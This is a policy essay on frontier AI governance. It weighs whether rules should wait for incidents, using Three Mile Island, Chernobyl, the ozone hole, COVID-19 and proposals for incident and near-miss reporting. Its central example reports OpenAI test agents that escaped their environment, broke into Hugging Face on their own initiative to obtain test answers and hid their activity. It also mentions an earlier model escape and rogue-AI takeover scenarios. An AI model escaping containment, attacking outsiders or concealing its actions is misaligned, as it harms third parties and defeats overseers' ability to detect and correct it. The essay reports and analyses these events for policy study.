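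None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan's change of position is striking because six months earlier she had helped write the draft that barred state rules. The breach and the incidents after it probably contributed, but Obernolte is also no longer formally on the bill, and the Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January. Trahan no longer needs to agree a text with a Republican partner, so she has less reason to give up state laws.

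The angriest hearings in Congress that week were about another scandal, claims that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Lawmakers were already planning more hearings on the subject.

### Warning shot or advertisement?

Covino and colleagues call the breach "a clear warning shot", a term for an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of worse to come. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, similarly told the senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." The breach was the first publicly confirmed case in which AI models chose a target on their own and carried out a whole attack on an uninvolved company. Covino and colleagues contrast it with the espionage of 2025, which people directed, and with an earlier test in which Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its environment because a simulated user had told it to.

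Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accepts that the breach was serious but disputes OpenAI's account of it. The company described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of a closed environment. Klonick, a law professor, argues that this description let the apology also serve as an advertisement, shortly before an expected stock market listing. She says OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, built a poor test environment and exposed another company to harm.

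She worries that regulators who believe the story will choose the wrong remedy. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful to control, and it does nothing about careless testing. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of test environments, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. Bad rules would also be hard to replace once companies had built their compliance around them. Her example is website cookie notices, which survive although hardly anyone thinks they work.

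Some of the evidence that has come out since Klonick wrote on 29 July supports her. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert, and its executives had reportedly ignored internal warnings. Other evidence supports those who see the breach as a warning shot. A badly built test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they hid what they were doing. Similar break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google also mean that one company's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, although carelessness across the industry could be.

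The two sides disagree more about how to explain the breach than about how to respond to it. Covino and colleagues also want reporting on internal models and independent checks on developers' safety work, and neither remedy depends on whether the models were brilliant or the staff were careless. Klonick feared that the kill switch would crowd out better ideas, but so far it has not. The accord calls for outside audits, Hawley and Murphy propose liability, and the SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, but none of these measures has legal force.

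### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

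The best evidence of what prompted Burnham is a letter from the AI Security Institute, dated the day before his speech. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told him there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They were particularly concerned that companies were using AI to develop more capable AI, with no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on the resulting systems. Officials had probably planned the letter and the speech together, since an international proposal usually takes more than a day to draft.

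Burnham also cited a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he told the committee there were signs that AI had helped the hackers. The attack may have helped him make his case, but it fits his proposal only loosely. An attacker who uses AI as a tool still controls it, whereas the institute's letter was about developers who might lose control of their own models. The content of the proposal therefore owes more to expert risk analysis than to the attack.

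Britain has no frontier AI law to go with the compact. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a domestic bill, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

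## Can frontier AI governance rely on incidents?

Incidents will probably continue to shape the rules for frontier AI. But a government that waits for them is gambling that people will recognise the first serious failure and that there will still be time to act. Past disasters suggest that people often miss or misread warnings. Nobody can know in advance whether there will be time, which is the best argument for writing some rules before a serious failure happens.

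### Why many people expect incidents to shape the rules

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans knew that Soviet science was advancing, but this had not shaken their confidence. By 1959, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses this example to argue that a shock reveals little new but makes people see what the known facts mean.

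Some AI leaders have said they would respond to such evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that much stronger regulation may become justified, but that this will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". *Preparing for a warning shot*, which quotes him, explains why failures short of catastrophe now look more likely than they once did. Early writers on AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, expected a dangerous system to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so nobody would see a partial failure first. But developers now replace their models often, and a model that expected to be retrained might act early and clumsily. Models also have uneven abilities, so one might start something it could not finish.

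The essay appeared before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the breach fits its account fairly well, since the agents escaped but did not stay hidden. However, they were only trying to get the answers to a test, which is far from the bid for power that the early writers feared.

An incident's severity does not by itself determine how much it will affect regulation. At a 2026 conference in Dublin, the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall told a panel of regulators and researchers that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). He thought that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine also mattered.

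### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

Governments responded very differently to four of the disasters that people most often compare with AI. Five conditions seem to make an international agreement more likely: a body that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, shared political interests, and an available remedy.

| Event | Body in place | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Remedy ready | International result |
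|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not until late 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the US |

About 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island, although the reactor released very little radiation. Other governments sent observers and studied the American reports but saw little need for a treaty, because the accident had exposed weaknesses that the United States could fix by itself. American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their safety records.

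The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted one convention on warning other countries of an accident and another on helping afterwards. The agency already employed the necessary engineers and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Nuclear companies around the world then founded an association modelled on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island, so that remedy spread abroad only after a second and much worse accident.

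Chemists predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted limits for a decade. United Nations talks were already under way when British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, endorsed international limits the next year and expected to sell substitutes.

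COVID-19 killed far more people than the other three disasters combined, with estimates of 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and took more than three years to finish it. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement and leaves unsettled for now how countries will share samples of dangerous viruses. Rivalry between the United States and China and the argument over where the virus came from slowed cooperation. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that most scientists still favour a natural origin, while several American agencies lean towards a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence.

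These four cases cannot show which of the conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. All four disasters had a suitable international body, so having one cannot explain why the results differed, although it probably explains why the Chernobyl conventions came so quickly. Agreement did not require a clear cause. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and the aircraft measurements that settled the matter came out a few weeks later. Governments reached an agreement in exactly the cases where harm crossed borders. Aligned interests and a ready remedy were both present in exactly the cases where governments agreed within three years, so these cases cannot separate the effects of the two. The main sign that governments' interests were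 aligned is also that they agreed quickly, so this condition nearly restates the result.

The choice of cases also matters, since these four are famous and people who write about AI already cite them. Governments agreed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a disaster in either place. SARS, a respiratory disease, killed about 800 people in 2003, and two years later the members of the World Health Organization adopted binding new rules on reporting outbreaks. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and was handled by the same agency, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

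Most of the conditions look unfavourable for AI. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the standing to bring rivals together and draft a treaty, and the United States and China are competing to lead. The cause of the Hugging Face breach became clear mainly because OpenAI came forward, and the breach directly harmed one company.

### Who decides that something was a warning?

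The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that nobody can observe a warning shot, because calling an event a warning is an interpretation. People who promise to worry once they see a warning are therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them. Gwern's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in early 2023. Some people saw this as an alarming sign of what a more capable system might do, while Microsoft treated it as a bug to patch and others made memes and songs about it. An early failure by a weak system will usually look incompetent and often funny.

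People can also take a near miss as reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke up during launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance. Gwern thinks it explains why investigators find so many ignored warnings after an accident.

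Some campaigners for AI regulation conclude that an event works as a warning only for people who already have an explanation ready, so they need to persuade people beforehand rather than hope for a warning. In an invented example, an AI system that balances the load for several electricity companies causes blackouts in three regions over a fortnight. The first company blames a storm, the second blames a software update, and the third, on its lawyers' advice, says nothing. Investigators find the common cause eight months later, when most people have settled on one of the earlier explanations. The earthquake engineers, by contrast, had spent years preparing their case, so they were ready to tell Congress which buildings had collapsed and why.

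*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that if COVID-19, which killed millions, did not lead governments to deal properly with the risk of worse pandemics, there is little reason to expect better after an AI accident. A reply under the essay points out that COVID-19 is one example, and suggests looking at the ban on biological weapons, the limits on CFCs and the repair of computers before the year 2000. Another reader thought Soares had expected governments to act rationally and lost all hope in them when they did not.

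The replies are right that one case proves little, but their examples are easier problems than AI. The year 2000 bug had a fixed date and a known repair. The countries that banned biological weapons in 1972 mostly saw little military use for them, whereas governments that limit frontier AI would be giving up something they want.

People can partly break Gwern's circularity by saying beforehand what they would count as a warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends such commitments because they are harder to bend once money and reputations are at stake. They would also restrain people who already believe the danger is great and have a motive to find a warning in every ambiguous event.

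### Failures that come too late or leave no trace

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that an AI much more capable than people would not reveal itself through a clumsy mistake. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, concludes that a visible disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker system, and that people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they should hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

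*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, written by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development, tests several imagined disasters against criteria for producing an effective response. The event must come early enough, happen suddenly and surprise people, and the public must connect it with AI and turn against further development as a result. A pandemic caused with AI's help would be sudden and terrible, but people might never connect it with AI. Scientists would first have to show that someone had made the virus, and investigators would then have to find the conversations in which an AI system had helped. A careful attacker would spread the questions over several accounts, or use a model on a private computer, leaving no record with any company.

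The same essay contrasts two cyberattacks to show what makes an impression. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing system of an American fuel pipeline. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. If attacks that use AI become more common gradually, there may be no single day when the public notices.

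These judgments are about events that have not happened, and the essay's supporters of a halt have a reason to be pessimistic about waiting. But their point about timing does not depend on the details. If there is a 10% chance that the first serious accident is beyond repair, waiting has a 10% chance of failing, however well governments would respond to a repairable one.

A dangerous failure can also stay inside a company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and an alert about the agents' activity two weeks earlier had stayed internal. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but not learn what that person did next, while the police or a hospital may see the harm but not know that a model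 contributed.

### The case for smaller incidents and public statements

A more hopeful view is that governments do not need a catastrophe to act, because public concern already grows with each smaller event. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, yet it seems to have changed what members of Congress were willing to propose. Public statements can also have an effect. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023 came shortly before Britain announced the Bletchley summit, although ChatGPT had helped make both possible.

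Some who hold this view add that AI differs from tobacco or oil spills because it threatens politicians themselves. Politicians could wait for a disaster that would kill other people, but a rogue AI might kill them or take away their power. On this view, nuclear weapons are a better comparison because governments understood their danger early. But understanding the danger did not prevent an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads because their leaders feared falling behind even more.

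Small accidents also help engineers, whatever their effect on public opinion. Aircraft investigators learn from crashes how faults combine in ways designers did not foresee, and AI engineers could learn similar lessons from detailed records of AI failures. But public arguments about blame give companies a reason to release as little detail as possible.

### What rules written after incidents miss

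A rule that follows a disaster usually deals with that disaster. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl covered warning and assistance, but the IAEA's members did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

The response to an incident can also go too far. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress responded by tightening American drug law and requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year. Others attributed part of the fall to causes that also affected other countries. Few voters notice when a medicine arrives late, so there was little pressure to revise the rule.

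Governance that relies on incidents has the most trouble with harms that have no clear date. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can say when this began, how much of it ChatGPT causes, or which conversation would count as the incident. A chatbot that made thousands of people slightly more ill would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, which requires mass harm from a single incident.

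Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the Dublin panel that governments had needed whistleblowers and leaked internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media. He expects chatbots to be harder because the harm happens in private conversations. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) attributes the delay in acting on social media partly to the lack of any duty to monitor or report harm.

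Rules based on forecasts can miss incidents that do happen. The state laws on critical safety incidents were based on forecasts of mass harm, and the Hugging Face breach was probably too small to fall under them.

### Must the evidence come first?

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of AI risks before adopting rules that commit them heavily. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton went further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), writing that estimates of the chance of disaster from a future, more general AI mean little because there are no past data to check them against. Governor Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

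Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold most of the information and publish what suits them. After the Bing chatbot's threats, Microsoft never released a public report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires companies to record risks, the evidence legislators ask for may never exist.

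Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing *substantive* rules from *process* rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. A process rule governs how the developer works, such as a requirement to register the model, assess its risks or report incidents. Food law has both, since it bans some ingredients and requires labels that list the rest. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing evidence.

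They listed 15 such measures and checked which ones seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety, and two others were only proposals. California, New York and Illinois have since required incident reports, so the US total would be higher today if it included state law.

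Opponents of early rules worry about their cost and permanence. Each process rule may look cheap, but a small company may have to hire staff to comply with 15 of them, and regulators can accumulate large numbers of documents that nobody reads. The information these rules produce may also lead to stricter rules or lawsuits later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would mean the evidence had persuaded people, as supporters of evidence-based policy want. They think the cost to companies is small compared with the possible harm, but they do not estimate either.

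They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties should have been disclosed, but they do not show that the argument is wrong. The same article called for incident reporting and monitoring, without saying what part regulators should play. The two sides therefore disagree less about what information society needs than about whether the law should force companies to provide it. In California the disagreement has narrowed further, because Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report that probably led to SB 53's disclosure and incident-reporting requirements.

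### Who should report, and to whom?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It finds that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. People who might lose their jobs or be fined will keep quiet about mistakes, while a system that protects them does little to hold anyone responsible.

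| System | Who reports | To whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide AI systems | National regulators | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
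| American aviation | Pilots, controllers and other staff | NASA, the space agency | Any safety concern | None, as it is voluntary |
| American railways | Railway staff | NASA | Close calls | None, as it is voluntary |

Aviation's reporting system is the usual model for learning from incidents. NASA runs it because the agency does not regulate airlines. Staff remove names from the reports, which the aviation regulator generally cannot use to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

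The railway system copied this design, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it achieved little. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already keep technical details secret. Aviation also had strong unions to protect staff who reported mistakes, and the AI industry has almost none.

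A law can require reports from companies that would never report incidents voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. The wording of "critical safety incident" may matter as much for AI incident reporting.

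Members of the public also need a way to report incidents. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

### Learning from near misses

Most failures do no harm, so a system that records only harm misses most of the lessons. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI were similar, an industry with five harmful incidents a year would have up to 1,500 near misses.

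No binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses in general, according to Gomez and colleagues. Some researchers want every incident and near miss reported, whatever its severity. Others fear that officials could not read all the reports. A general reporting rule might have brought OpenAI's ignored alert on 27 June to a regulator's attention before the break-in. But staff would first have had to recognise the alert as a near miss, and they had decided that the test could continue.

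Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that companies must always report, even if no harm has followed. Health authorities treat smallpox this way, requiring notification of even a single case anywhere. For AI, the list would cover help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model, and a developer losing control of a model. They tested a fuller set of eight criteria on ten real incidents. Under these criteria, five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. The exercise illustrates how the criteria work more than it tests their accuracy, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results.

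Regulators could monitor slow harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some every month and investigate when losses exceed a set level. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users showing warning signs is 70 in every 100,000. If a regulator set the limit 20% higher, the company would have to report once the rate passed 84. This avoids having to identify a single incident, but it treats the present rate as normal. With around 700 million weekly users, almost 100,000 more people could show warning signs each week before the company had to report. Someone other than the company should therefore decide whether the starting rate is acceptable.

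### Writing the response beforehand

The Montreal Protocol also offers a model for acting before the evidence is complete. It first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it scheduled regular scientific reviews of the evidence. Once scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole, governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out. They did not have to negotiate a new treaty because the Protocol already provided for stricter limits.

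A law on frontier AI could work the same way. It could require developers to report every time a model escapes from a test environment. If an escaped model then broke into someone else's systems, the regulator could suspend that kind of test until an outside inspector approved the repairs. Under such a law, an official would have had a procedure to follow in July 2026, while members of Congress were still introducing bills. Legislators could also debate the threshold calmly, before they knew which company it would affect.

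The first version of such a law would probably count reported escapes towards a suspension, a mistake that aviation regulators learned to avoid. A company that searched its logs carefully would then look worse than one that never checked. The law would work better if it protected reports of near misses and penalized only break-ins that reach outsiders, who can report them independently. Hugging Face, for example, announced the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.
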